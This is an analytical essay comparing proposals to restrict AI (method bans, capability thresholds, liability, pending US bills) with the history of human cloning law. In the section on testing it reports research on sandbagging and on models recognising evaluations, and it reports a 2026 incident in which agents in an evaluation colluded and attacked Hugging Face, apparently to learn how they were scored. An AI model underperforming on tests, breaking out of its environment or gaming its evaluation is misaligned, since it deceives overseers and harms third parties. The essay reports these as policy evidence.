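Compute caps become less effective as algorithms improve, so MIRI's 2025 draft agreement (Scher et al.) combines a cap with limits on research. According to Barnett's summary, the draft would restrict research that undermines the cap, such as work that increases general-purpose AI capabilities or makes it easier to spread training across many small sites. He thinks governments would probably need such restrictions to restrain AI progress for more than a few months.

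Two other plans rely less on policing research. *A Narrow Path*, by Andrea Miotti and colleagues, would forbid AI systems that improve other AI systems or can break out of their environment. Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* combines compute caps with strict liability, aimed mainly at systems that are at once highly autonomous, general and intelligent.

A restriction on research that increases general-purpose capabilities depends on someone recognising such research in advance. The transformer architecture began as a method for machine translation, a narrow and useful task, and a committee reviewing the project in 2017 could reasonably have approved it. A committee could also reasonably approve research on making chips do ordinary arithmetic faster, which helps weather forecasters as well as AI developers.

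Much of this research is also easy to hide. By Barnett's figures, a single H100 chip running at 40% of its top speed could complete the original transformer experiments in about 28 hours. Inspectors can find a large data centre by its cooling equipment, but they would have no chance of finding one chip.

Governments would therefore have to watch people. Barnett suggests tracking researchers and interviewing them regularly about their work. Few people can advance the leading models, so others might notice if a government recruited many of them for a secret programme. But researchers could move to a country that refused to cooperate, and states might keep inspectors out of classified programmes. Of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared, only two would monitor where researchers work, while five would protect whistleblowers.

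If AI systems could do the research themselves, interviews with people would reveal much less. A research ban therefore probably also needs to limit automated research, and that limit has the same definitional problems as the self-improvement bills.

### Metzinger's moratorium

In 2021 the philosopher Thomas Metzinger proposed a global moratorium, lasting until 2050, on research that "directly aims at or knowingly risks" creating artificial consciousness. Metzinger, who had served on the European Commission's expert group on AI, feared that conscious machines might suffer and that copying them could multiply the suffering enormously. He meant the proposal as a first draft, and further research could justify narrowing the moratorium, repealing it early or extending it beyond 2050.

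His wording does not name an architecture, so a new one would not automatically be exempt. But whether the ban applies depends on what the researchers aim at or know. If two laboratories trained identical models, only the one whose staff had considered the risk of consciousness would clearly break the rule, so a laboratory could avoid the ban by never considering that risk. Removing the word "knowingly" would prevent this, but the ban might then cover almost any advanced AI, because there is no accepted test for consciousness. Scientists who work on embryo models similarly lack an accepted test for pain.

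### How many of these are method bans?

Most of these proposals join a method to something else.

| Proposal | What triggers it | Kind of rule |
|---|---|---|
| Cohen and colleagues | Design for long-term planning, together with dangerous ability | Mechanism and capability |
| Hypothetical ban on latent reasoning | How a model does its reasoning | Pure mechanism |
| Khanna's bill | Self-improvement or changes to a model's own controls, without approval | Mostly mechanism |
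| Bonta and Becker's bill | Share of compute spent on self-improvement | Mechanism and proxy |
| MIRI's research restrictions | Research expected to raise general capabilities or weaken the cap | Capability, applied to research |
| Metzinger's moratorium | Research that aims at or knowingly risks consciousness | Capability and the researchers' intention or knowledge |

Khanna's bill is hard to classify because self-improvement is both an ability and a way of making the next model. A ban on self-improvement is a mechanism rule, but a ban on any model capable of it would be a capability rule and would apply even if the developer never used the model for AI research.

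### The case for banning a method

A government can forbid a method before any dangerous system exists. This matters more for AI than for most technologies, because a finished model is easy to copy. Barnett notes that a leading model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. He adds that the best open models occupy about one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. A government that deleted a dangerous model would have trouble proving to its rivals that no copy remained.

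Britain's experience with cloning supports legislating early without trying to predict the technique. The 1990 clause was written around a predicted technique and did not cover the method that produced Dolly. The 2001 ban on implanting clones also came early, but it covered every method except fertilisation. A ban on reinforcement learning would have the same gap as the 1990 clause if the next dangerous planning agent came from another kind of training.

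A method ban is also easier for developers to apply. A company knows before it spends anything whether it intends to use reinforcement learning, but it may not know whether its model has a banned ability until the model is finished. Cohen told MPs that a regulator could look at the design of the training algorithm even if nobody could interpret the model it produced.

The best argument for Cohen's proposal is that the method itself may be the source of the danger. British opponents of cloning objected to the cloned child, or to the creation of cloned embryos, and cared little about the laboratory technique, so a new technique with the same result defeated the purpose of the ban. Cohen objects to the incentives that a certain kind of training creates. If he is right about them, a developer who switches to a method without those incentives has served the law's purpose.

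Cohen has designed one such alternative, "boxed myopic AI". The agent works with a person in a sealed room and is designed to maximize only its rewards within a single session. The session ends when the person presses the button that opens the door, so changing the outside world would not increase the agent's rewards. Cohen admits that the design would be inconvenient for many commercial uses.

The same defence does not work for the self-improvement bills. Their supporters fear that AI development will become too fast for people to control, and this could happen whether a model improved itself, improved another model or wrote changes for an employee to approve.

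### The case against

Definitions written around a method may need revision as researchers refine their ideas. In 2023 Cohen asked MPs to target long-term planning agents that use "a learned model of the world", but the definition in the 2024 article doesn't require such a model. Some reinforcement learning systems choose actions without an explicit model of the world, so a law based on the 2023 wording might have missed them. A court might not fill such a gap, as the literal reading of Britain's cloning ban showed.

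A ban on a training method would often cover useful systems too. Developers use reinforcement learning from human feedback to make chatbots helpful and to teach them to refuse dangerous requests, so a plain ban on reinforcement learning would forbid a technique that another regulator might require. Cohen said in 2024 that chatbots were technically reinforcement learners, but weak ones that owed their abilities to imitating human text. That distinction has become harder to maintain because developers have since put more compute into reinforcement learning, a trend Barnett noted in 2025.

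The 1990 cloning clause could have blocked mitochondrial donation if Parliament had kept it, which shows the risk of banning a method without a capability condition. Cohen's capability condition would reduce this risk by exempting weaker agents. That makes his proposal the most defensible of the method bans, provided governments can agree on how to measure capability. He suggested compute as a crude measure, but was unsure whether the threshold should be 10 to the "20 something" or "30 something" operations.

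Breaches of a method ban are also hard to detect from outside. A large training run uses a lot of electricity whether the developer is teaching a model to imitate text or to pursue rewards, and it may not be possible to tell from the finished model which method was used. Three of the eight agreements that Koopmanschap and Barten compared would have inspectors rerun declared workloads. This could expose a developer that had misdescribed its training, but it would not detect a run that the developer never declared.

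British embryo law dealt with a similar problem through licences and inspections. Khanna's bill would place independent auditors inside every leading AI company, who would report directly to the new agency. Without access of this kind, a ban on a training method or architecture would mainly restrict developers willing to report their methods honestly.

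## Can the law target what an AI system can do, or the harm it causes?

A developer may be able to avoid a ban on one training method by switching to another, but not a rule based on the system's capabilities or effects.

### A threshold, a test and a consequence

A capability rule has to state a level of ability, provide a test for it and attach a consequence to reaching it. AI companies wrote some of the first rules of this kind for themselves. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has two thresholds for help with chemical and biological weapons, a lower one for known kinds of weapon and a higher one for novel kinds. In its *System Card: Claude Opus 5.5* (September 2026), Anthropic treated that model as having reached the lower threshold. In November it judged that a later model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not reached the higher one. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz agreed with that judgement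 in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), but doubted that such tests would give advance warning of a sudden jump in ability.

The consequence is stricter safeguards. When Anthropic first applied them, to Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, they included filters to block help with these weapons and extra security against theft of the model. Anthropic had not established that Opus 4 had crossed the threshold, but it acted because it could no longer rule this out. Germany's embryo law handles doubt in a similar way, by presuming during the first 24 hours that a fertilised egg can develop.

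Anthropic sets the thresholds and judges the results, and it also earns money from releasing models. The European Union's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) gives this kind of arrangement some legal backing. The code is voluntary, but companies that sign it can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act. Its safety chapter names four dangers: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of human control. For each danger, a company has to define measurable tiers of model capability, including at least one that its model has not reached. The company may go ahead only if it finds the risk acceptable. The code does not set a common threshold for any of these dangers, so two companies could both follow it and set different thresholds.

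Ansari cites Carey, a scholar who objects that the AI Act leaves private companies to define the risks that trigger its strictest duties. Schuett and colleagues accept that developers' incentives differ from the public interest. But they also assume that regulators lack expertise and are better at judging a company's practices than at writing detailed rules. If those assumptions hold, company-written thresholds under close supervision are a reasonable start. However, a regulator without the expertise to write a threshold may not notice when a company has set one too high.

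### The call to prohibit superintelligence

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, published a *Statement on Superintelligence* that called for a prohibition on developing AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". The prohibition would last until scientists broadly agreed that developers could build such a system safely and controllably, and until the public strongly supported building it.

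This is a pure capability rule because it mentions no training method or amount of compute. Senator Sanders's bill would put a similar idea into law. Barrett (2026), in *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*, reports that the ban would be permanent and that a new Cabinet-level department would police the industry.

The definition in the 2025 statement would exclude a model that surpassed every human at hacking and virology but was poor at many ordinary tasks, even though those two abilities might be the dangerous ones. The prohibition also applies to development, so the authorities would have to act before a finished system existed to test. They would need some sign that a developer was close to building a prohibited system, such as a precursor ability or a very large training run.

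Unlike a short public statement, a statute with criminal penalties could not safely leave these questions open, because a court may read a prohibition literally, as the House of Lords did with Britain's cloning ban.

### Three bills in Congress

In early December 2026, three serious bills on frontier AI were pending in the US Congress. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) explain in *The strongest AI bills yet* that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

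The *FRONTIER Act* uses training compute as a proxy to select which models to cover, then regulates them by capability. The July version of the U.S. House of Representatives bill (2026), which its sponsors have since revised, covers general models that took more than 10^26 operations to train, the same figure that California and New York use. Developers with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years would have to publish their own thresholds for dangerous capabilities, assess each model against them, and use the results to decide whether to release the model or even use it internally. Developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending would also face assessment by a private organisation with a government licence.

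These thresholds have to identify capabilities that could pose a "catastrophic risk", which the July text defines by a possible effect. The risk must be a foreseeable one that a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also be of a listed kind:

- the model gives help with a weapon that is not publicly available
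- the model carries out a cyberattack, or acts that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did them, with no meaningful human oversight
- the model evades the control of its developer or user

A developer has to forecast harm from capability test results. Assessors then judge whether the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. A very useful model could therefore be acceptable despite a danger that would rule out a less useful one. British embryo law does not allow this weighing after day 14, however valuable the experiment.

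The July text also lets officials raise the compute threshold but not lower it. Officials must consider advances in algorithmic efficiency, which are a reason to lower the threshold. If developers learned to produce a dangerous ability with 10^25 operations, the regulator could not bring those models within the Act unless Congress amended it.

According to the Office of Rep. Trahan's (2026) summary of the same version, the Commerce Department could suspend a model after finding in writing that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk.

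Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, according to Targeted News Service. It would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues say this would formalise what the Trump administration already does. Independent organisations would do the testing, as they would under the FRONTIER Act.

The SAFE AI Act would instead place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before release or internal use. Models would have to meet government safety standards. The Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) adds that companies would face civil penalties for violations. The draft would also let CAISI, the government's AI testing centre, require companies to stay within "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities or on inputs" to development.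 A limit on growth in capabilities is unusual because it could apply to a company that had no dangerous models yet.

| Bill | What brings a model or developer under the bill | When the government can intervene | Who tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, July text | More than 10^26 operations, with heavier duties for larger companies | On a finding of imminent catastrophic risk | Licensed private organisations |
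| MONITOR Act | A plan to release an advanced model | Before release | Independent organisations |
| SAFE AI Act, draft | A plan to release a frontier model or use it internally | Before either step, or when capabilities grow too fast | Government evaluators |

Each of the three rules first selects models by their size or by what the developer plans to do with them, and only then considers what they can do. None is a pure capability rule, because a model that the first step misses is never assessed for its capabilities.

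### What a capability test can miss

Testers can't measure a model's capabilities until the model exists, so a capability rule usually cannot stop anyone from building a dangerous one. Developers can reduce this problem by testing unfinished versions during training. The EU code suggests when to run these tests, including when training reaches set amounts of compute. Here, those amounts only determine when a test takes place.

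Tests can also understate what a model can do. Suppose a model completes a dangerous task on 1% of attempts, and the attempts are independent. A tester who tries 50 times will see no success about 60% of the time. A determined user who tries 300 times has a 95% chance of at least one success. The tester could also make 300 attempts, but the regulator would have to decide how many failed attempts are enough.

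The test result also depends on what the tester gives the model. Ansari explains that a modest model can become a powerful agent when connected to software tools and lasting memory. Users may add these after the test, and those with a copy of the model may fine-tune it to remove its safeguards. The EU code is meant to account for this. Under it, companies should draw out at least as much ability in testing as a realistic misuser could.

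The potential test for embryos raised the same question about outside help. The European Court of Justice counted only what an egg could become "in itself". A safety rule for AI cannot sensibly exclude later changes, because the people it is meant to stop are the most likely to make them. But almost every general model would fail a test that allowed unlimited fine-tuning and tools, much as a potential test that allowed unlimited help could cover a reprogrammed skin cell.

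Unlike an embryo, an AI model may also recognise that someone is testing it. Needham and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, asked models to tell records of tests from records of real use. The best model did much better than chance, though not as well as people. *AI Sandbagging* (van der Weij and colleagues, 2024) showed that models could, when instructed to, do badly on tests of dangerous knowledge while still doing well on ordinary tests. These results make a low score weaker evidence of safety than it would be for a machine that could not tell a test from real use, though neither proves that a model will hide an ability without being told to.

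A test can cause the harm it is meant to prevent. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board. About 700 of them joined the attack, and they seemed to be mainly trying to learn how the evaluation was scored. Rep. Sara Jacobs cited models that "break out of test environments" as a reason for the SAFE AI Act, according to her office. But a rule that applied only before release would not by itself have prevented this incident, because it happened during testing.

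METR's November 2026 report, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*, describes a further problem, which is that models become harder to test as they complete longer tasks. A model's "time horizon" is the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that it completes half the time. Public models now reach up to 27 hours on METR's newer tasks, and the figure is doubling about every 3.6 months. Testers therefore need longer tasks and people who can spend days or weeks on each one to provide a comparison. Many long tasks also have no answer that a computer can check.

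Hashim and colleagues criticise the SAFE AI Act because most of its measures would take 18 months to start, although the emergency power to halt a model would begin almost at once. At METR's current rate, a 27-hour time horizon would double five times in 18 months, to about 860 hours, or roughly five months of full-time work. Nobody knows whether the trend will last that long, but any test Congress wrote into the Act today would probably be too easy by the time it applied.

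Direct experiments on people avoid some of these problems but are slow. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong and colleagues, February 2026) reports a randomised trial with 153 novices in a real laboratory. Access to AI models made no significant difference to whether they completed a core set of biology tasks. The trial is better evidence about amateurs than a written quiz, because someone who can recite a procedure may still fail to carry it out. But the models were more than half a year old when the results came out, so a regulator could not have relied on the trial to judge a new model.

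### Waiting for the harm

An effect rule avoids most of these measurement problems, because once a model has caused harm nobody has to predict whether it could. California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over the Hugging Face attack. According to the *Los Angeles Times*, the state alleges that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. The state could have made the same allegation about agents built in an entirely new way, because it does not depend on how OpenAI trained the agents, how much compute it used or whether the agents had crossed a capability threshold.

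Liability still leaves courts with hard questions. California has to persuade the court that OpenAI should have foreseen the attack and done more to prevent it. In other cases there may be several possible defendants. One company may train a model, a second may fine-tune it, a third may connect it to other software, and a customer may give it the instruction that leads to the harm. Ansari treats these as separate roles because each gives a person different ways to defeat a safeguard. A victim would have to work out which of these parties was responsible.

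Several proposals would make such claims easier. The SAFE AI Act would hold developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. This would suit a case like the July attack if the court accepted that the developer had not intended it. Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* describes a separate draft from a House Democrat that would help people harmed by AI to sue developers. Senate negotiators have considered giving AI companies a duty of care, which would require them to take reasonable precautions. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reports that their draft would combine this duty with a power to block unsafe models and override state AI laws.

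The threat of paying damages can change what a company does before any harm occurs, but only up to the amount the company can pay. The economist Steven Shavell called this the judgment-proof problem in 1986. Suppose a company worth $500 billion is about to release a model that has a 1% chance of causing $10 trillion in damage. The expected damage is $100 billion. But a court could take no more than the company has, so the company's expected liability is at most 1% of $500 billion, or $5 billion. If it considered only that liability, it would refuse to pay $6 billion for a safeguard that removed the danger.

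Compulsory insurance would raise the amount available to victims, but no insurer could cover a catastrophe that killed much of the population. There might also be nobody left to sue, or no working court. Even a smaller disaster can be impossible to reverse. If a company publishes a model that anyone can download and someone uses it to make a weapon, a judge can order the company to pay damages but cannot recall the copies people have already downloaded.

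Restrictions on use have a similar limit. They work reasonably well on a bank or an employer, which has a reputation and a regulator and wants to stay in business, but they do little to stop someone who already intends to commit mass murder. And Ansari notes that developers can now compress capable models to run on consumer hardware, where no cloud provider can see what the user is doing.

Britain's 2001 cloning Act made it an offence to implant a cloned embryo, whether or not a child was born. The law therefore applied before a birth, which a prison sentence could not have undone. The equivalent for AI is to act before a developer releases a dangerous model, or before it builds one.

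### Why capability rules are still worth having

To act before harm occurs, the law needs some sign of danger. Capability has a clear advantage over method and compute as that sign, because it is much closer to what people are worried about. A legislature that fears AI help with biological weapons can name that ability in the statute. The rule would then cover a model that gained the ability through distillation, longer reasoning or a technique that nobody has invented yet. It would also leave courts much less to work out than the 1990 Act did in 2003, when British judges had to infer from the rest of the Act that Parliament had meant to protect cloned embryos.

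A regulator can replace a bad test without changing the rule, so the weaknesses of today's tests are not a decisive objection. Under the FRONTIER Act's July text, organisations that want a licence to assess developers would have to explain how their methods will keep pace with the technology, and the government would revoke the licence of any whose methods had become obsolete. If a law bans the wrong training method, however, the legislature has to amend it to correct the mistake.

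But a better test may not exist yet, and people may trust a model too much because it passed a poor one. When testing leaves doubt about a model, the effect of a capability rule depends on who has to resolve that doubt. Under the MONITOR Act, a developer could not release an advanced model without approval, so an inconclusive test could delay its release. Under the July version of the FRONTIER Act, the government would have to find imminent catastrophic risk before suspending a model, so the same test result could leave the model in use.

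## Why has no one cloned a human, and do the same conditions hold for AI?

People who want to halt the most dangerous AI research often point to human cloning as a technology the world has chosen not to use. Scientists have cloned human embryos and produced live cloned monkeys, but there is no verified birth of a cloned human. How much we can learn from this about AI depends on why nobody has cloned a human.

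### The record so far

Several people promised to clone a human after the announcement of Dolly the sheep in 1997. Greely (2020) recounts what became of them in *Human reproductive cloning*. The fertility doctors Severino Antinori, who had wanted to work in Britain, and Panayiotis Zavos both said they had started cloned pregnancies, but neither announced a birth. Clonaid, an organisation set up by the Raëlian religious movement, announced the birth of a cloned girl called Eve in December 2002 and claimed 14 clones by 2004. It let nobody test the children independently, although a test would have been easy because a clone's nuclear DNA matches the donor's almost exactly.

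Mainstream researchers wanted to clone human embryos to obtain stem cells rather than babies. For years they failed because the embryos died before reaching five or six days old, when scientists can extract the cells. The South Korean scientist Hwang Woo Suk reported success in 2004 and 2005, but his results were fraudulent. Shoukhrat Mitalipov's team in Oregon used more than 15,000 monkey eggs trying to clone monkey embryos, and obtained stem cells from some of the embryos in 2007. In 2013 the team cloned human embryos and derived two lines of stem cells from them, partly by adding caffeine to the culture fluid. A year later it also derived stem cells from embryos cloned from adults' cells, and other laboratories soon repeated the work.

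In January 2018 a Chinese group reported the first monkeys cloned by Dolly's method. About 80 embryos produced six pregnancies and two live births. The group used fetal cells, whereas Dolly was cloned from an adult cell. Futurism treats that difference as a remaining gap between primate cloning and Dolly.

Nothing reported in 2026 changes this record. In July the American millionaire Bryan Johnson announced that he had cloned himself "as a newborn", but he had only made stem cells from his own cells (Landymore, 2026, *Bryan Johnson Says He’s Cloned Himself “As a Newborn”*). In October the scientists who produced Chile's first cloned horse said that "it would not be complicated to clone humans" and that only ethics stood in the way (Castro, 2026, *The researchers who achieved Chile’s first cloned horse*). They may be too confident, because cloning is still inefficient and costly (Dushyanthen,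 2026, *30 years since Dolly the sheep was born*), and a horse breeder can accept failed pregnancies that a doctor could not.

### How much does the law explain?

Many countries ban cloning children, but Greely notes that many others never have, and no treaty requires them to. On 8 March 2005 the UN General Assembly adopted a Declaration on Human Cloning by 84 votes to 34, with 37 abstentions and 36 members absent. The declaration calls on states to prohibit all forms of human cloning that are "incompatible with human dignity and the protection of human life" (United Nations, 2005). It is not binding, and fewer than half of the members voted for it.

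Despite the split vote, countries widely agreed on banning reproductive cloning. Britain, China and India all wanted to prohibit cloned babies, but voted against the declaration because they said the text could be read as also banning the cloning of embryos for research. Singapore's delegate said that every country agreed on banning reproductive cloning and that others had "hijacked" the plan for a treaty. Costa Rica's delegate blamed a small group of states that rejected any mention of human life. In 2003, according to UN records from the time, the Assembly's legal committee had voted 80 to 79 to put off work on a binding convention. A treaty limited to cloned babies might have passed, but too many governments preferred no treaty to one that didn't also ban research cloning.

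The United States is a good test of how much law matters, because it has no federal ban on human cloning. FDA's *Therapeutic Cloning and Genome Modification* says nuclear transfer "remains legal", though federal money cannot pay for it. The New Atlantis' *State Laws on Human Cloning* (2015) counted seven states that clearly banned all human cloning and ten that banned only cloning to produce children, which left most states in neither group.

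Cloners still faced some legal pressure. In 1998 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) announced in a letter that anyone who wanted to clone a person needed its permission, which it would refuse because of unresolved safety questions. The New Atlantis reports that this letter went only to research review boards and led to no follow-up action. But the FDA sent another letter in 2001, which Greely writes stopped Clonaid's work at a laboratory in West Virginia. Clonaid then moved to the Bahamas. Antinori likewise turned to Britain when a court ruling seemed to have left cloning unregulated there. Laws apparently delayed determined cloners by making them move, but did not persuade them to give up.

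Mitalipov's team is more informative than either of them because it had shown that it could clone human embryos in the laboratory. It never tried to transfer one to a woman. The team worked in Oregon, which is on neither of the two state lists, so a cloning ban can't explain why it didn't try, though the FDA might have stopped an attempt. Law is part of the explanation, but probably not the largest part.

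### The other explanations

Technical difficulty explains why no one cloned a human in the early years, but it explains the years since 2013 less well. Two births from about 80 cloned monkey embryos is a success rate of about 2.5%. Science News' *Dolly Was Lucky* reports that Alan Colman, one of the scientists behind Dolly, cited data in which 8 to 12% of human IVF embryos led to a live birth. By those figures, monkey cloning was a fifth to a third as efficient as IVF, though the two rates may not count embryos from the same stage. A clinic with enough eggs, money and willing women could keep trying at that rate.

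The risk to the child and the woman is a stronger deterrent. Cloned animals can grow so large in the womb that they endanger the mother at delivery. Colman thought his colleagues exaggerated the harm because most of them abhorred the idea of cloning people. In some of the results he presented, 95 to 100% of the cloned pigs, cows and sheep that reached birth were thriving. Those figures leave out the animals that died before birth, and such deaths would matter a great deal to a woman carrying a clone. The safety objection also lasts longer than the animal results alone would justify, because a doctor could not show that cloning was safe for humans without first trying it on a child who had no say.

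Professional norms deter most scientists, since a doctor who cloned a child would probably lose their career. But the Chinese scientist He Jiankui broke an equally strong norm by editing the genes of embryos that became babies. He announced their births in 2018, and a court later sentenced him to three years in prison. Given his example, it is odd that no scientist with similar ambitions has tried cloning. Greely suggests that gene editing drew attention away from cloning, because an "improved" child seems more exciting than a copy.

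According to Business Insider, the lack of a good enough reason to clone a human is arguably the biggest explanation for why no one has done it. A clone would be a later-born twin with its own personality, so it could not replace anyone. Greely doubts that the public has absorbed this. He points out that there are still grieving parents who want a lost child back, and more vain billionaires than ever. People also pay to clone dogs, and a champion polo team rides cloned ponies. But a few eager customers are not enough demand to support an industry, and couples who simply want a baby have easier options.

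Demand for organs could provide a motive for human cloning. According to Silicon Canals, *MIT Technology Review* reported that the Silicon Valley company R3 Bio had discussed growing cloned human bodies without functioning brains to supply replacement organs. The company categorically denies this.

Researchers also lost much of their reason to perfect the method. They had hoped to clone a patient's cells, take stem cells from the embryo and grow tissue that the patient's immune system would accept. In 2006 Shinya Yamanaka added a few genes to ordinary mouse cells and turned them into cells very like embryonic stem cells. He and James Thomson separately did the same with human cells in 2007. These induced pluripotent stem cells carry the patient's own DNA and require no eggs or embryos. When Mitalipov's team made cloned human stem cells in 2013, researchers had already had this easier source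 for six years. Twenty years after Dolly's birth, AFP (2016) reported that other technologies had largely replaced human cloning as the great hope of regenerative medicine.

Induced stem cells removed a respectable reason for many laboratories to practise human nuclear transfer, although they don't help someone who wants a cloned baby. If research on nuclear transfer had continued on a large scale, more people would now know how to do it, and a rogue clinic could more easily hire one of them.

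The most plausible explanation combines these causes. The few people with the skill to clone a human have had little to gain and would have risked their careers, while the people who most wanted a clone lacked the skill. The law also made it harder for people who wanted a clone to get the skill they needed. Greely considered most of these explanations and still called the absence of any new attempt "a real mystery", so we can't be very sure how much each cause mattered.

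### Cloning as a precedent in the AI debate

In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* asked AI developers to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, for at least six months. It argued that society "has hit pause on other technologies with potentially catastrophic effects". A footnote gave human cloning as the first example, followed by changes to the human germline (DNA that children inherit), gain-of-function research (which can make viruses more dangerous) and eugenics.

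Cloning is an awkward example for that letter. Cloning a baby would wrong one child rather than cause a catastrophe for society, and bans on cloning have no end date, whereas the letter asked for a six-month pause. A week later, the Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) cited a better precedent, the 1975 Asilomar conference, where scientists who had halted some experiments with recombinant DNA agreed on rules for resuming the work. Cloning bans are closer to the indefinite prohibition on superintelligence that the institute proposed in 2025. The footnote's second example is also weak. He Jiankui had already edited embryos before the letter, and KSL's *Gene-edited babies are now closer to becoming a reality* describes growing pressure on that limit in 2026.

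Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, uses cloning more carefully. To show that restraint is ordinary, she lists human cloning among technologies that countries barely pursue despite their value, "without explicit coordination between those countries". The failure of the UN treaty supports her claim about coordination. Her claim that cloning is valuable is less convincing, and she offers it as a guess. The *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* at AI Impacts, where Grace works, collects cases in which someone could have expected substantial value from a technology but held back because of harm to others. Human cloning would be a weak example if hardly anyone expected much value from it.

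In Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022), the legal scholar Matthijs Maas argues that people underestimate how often restraint happens, because a technology that nobody built leaves little trace. They also tend to assume that an abandoned technology never worked. Maas has collected about 160 possible cases of restraint, though he says many need further analysis. *Paths Untaken* does not discuss cloning, but human cloning is a useful addition to his cases because the cloned monkeys make it hard to dismiss as impossible.

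He argues that restraint was more likely when a technology needed long development with nothing to sell along the way, when one institution controlled it, or when the public disliked it. He finds these features weak or absent in AI, and does not conclude that it will be easy to restrain.

### Do the same conditions hold for AI?

The clearest difference between human cloning and AI is money. Greely says that even the companies that clone pets and livestock serve small markets, whereas AI companies can sell each model they make on the way to a more dangerous one. Grace argues that economic pressure is weaker than people assume. She notes that US regulators banned human trials of strep A vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the infection was killing 500,000 people a year worldwide. She also argues that an AI likely to destroy the world would be worthless to its own maker. But that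 would not deter a company that thinks the danger is small or distant and still expects a profit.

Rivalry between countries adds to the pressure to develop AI, but it creates no similar pressure to clone humans. A government that cloned its best soldiers would wait about twenty years for them to grow up, and they would be no more capable than the originals, so other countries would have no reason to follow. Barnett argues that a country that slows its AI development on its own risks falling behind, so lasting restraint requires rivals to inspect one another. Grace reports a similar objection from the blogger Scott Alexander, who fears that a campaign to slow AI would mostly slow the United States and the more careful companies.

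Maas's best reply is the history of nuclear weapons, which shows that governments sometimes give up a military advantage. By his count, states undertook or considered between 31 and 38 nuclear weapons programmes and abandoned most of them. But several states kept their weapons, and if a single uncontrolled AI system could cause a global disaster, restraint by most countries would not be enough.

Fewer organisations can train the largest AI models than could attempt to clone a human, which helps AI regulators, at least for now. Fertility clinics around the world handle human eggs every day, and animal cloners know most of the other techniques needed. In its 2023 answers, the Future of Life Institute described the developers able to train the largest models as "a very small pool". A government can supervise a handful of companies individually. But the pool will grow as compute requirements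 fall, and it doesn't include anyone who only runs a copy of a finished model.

A breach is also easier to detect in AI than in cloning. A cloned pregnancy would look like any other, and nobody would have a reason to test the child's DNA. A secret clone could already exist, although anyone who cloned a human for fame would presumably have allowed a test. A large AI training run, by contrast, needs a data centre big enough to show up in satellite images. Barnett replies that states may refuse to let inspectors into military data centres, and that smuggled chips leave no formal records.

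Cloning requires human eggs and AI requires advanced chips, and both are scarce. To provide eggs, a woman has to take hormones and undergo a minor operation. At the success rate of the 2018 monkey cloning, one birth would take about 40 embryos, and therefore at least 40 eggs. Each attempt uses up its eggs, but they don't come from a factory where an inspector could count them. Advanced chips come from a few factories, but the same chips can train one model after another. Barnett thinks governments could track new chips much more easily than those already sold, and warns that states expecting a ban might stockpile chips.

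AI has no clear equivalent of induced stem cells. The nearest candidates are narrow systems, such as a model trained only to design drugs, and existing general models. Barnett's plan would preserve many of AI's benefits by letting people keep using existing models and allowing some training for safe, narrow purposes. But researchers switched to induced stem cells voluntarily, because the cells were simpler to make than cloned ones and less controversial. A company that wants a machine able to do any job would not see a drug-design model as a replacement. The safer substitute for cloning also created a new regulatory problem, since scientists later used reprogrammed skin cells to build embryo models.

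Like the 14-day rule, cloning bans also had the advantage of coming early. Britain banned implanting cloned embryos twelve years before Mitalipov's result, when no patient or company depended on the technique. A strict AI law today would affect products that people already use.

Given these conditions, cloning gives only modest reason to hope that AI can be restrained. An AI ban could be easier to enforce than a cloning ban because there are few capable actors, training runs are visible and chips are traceable. But cloning bans have hardly needed enforcement, because so few people who could clone a human have wanted to.

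### Whom does the law protect?

Embryo law mainly protects what scientists create. The 14-day rule limits what they may do to an embryo, and a ban on cloned babies is largely meant to protect the child. Most AI law protects people from the system. Metzinger's proposed moratorium on artificial consciousness is an exception, because it is meant to prevent machines from suffering.

A ban on AI systems that could kill millions may have to be more reliable than a ban on human cloning, because a single breach of the AI ban might defeat its purpose. If a clinic cloned a child next year, the harm would fall mostly on that child and the woman who carried it. The child would have the same rights as anyone else, and the ban could go on protecting others, so one breach in thirty years would be a good record.

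Experience also affects the reasons for the two kinds of law differently. Someone who thinks cloning violates human dignity, as the UN declaration implies, can keep that view even if cloning becomes safe. The FDA's objection is about safety, so better results in animals could eventually remove it. The case for restraining AI mostly resembles the FDA's because it relies on a forecast of harm. Each new model that causes no disaster makes that forecast less persuasive to the public, even if the next model is dangerous.

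Engineers might also be able to clone a human body without a functioning brain, which R3 Bio denies planning to do. Such a body could not suffer, so a person who opposes cloning only for the child's sake would have less to object to. Making an AI model unable to suffer would not resolve the concerns about AI in the same way, because the model might still help someone build a weapon.

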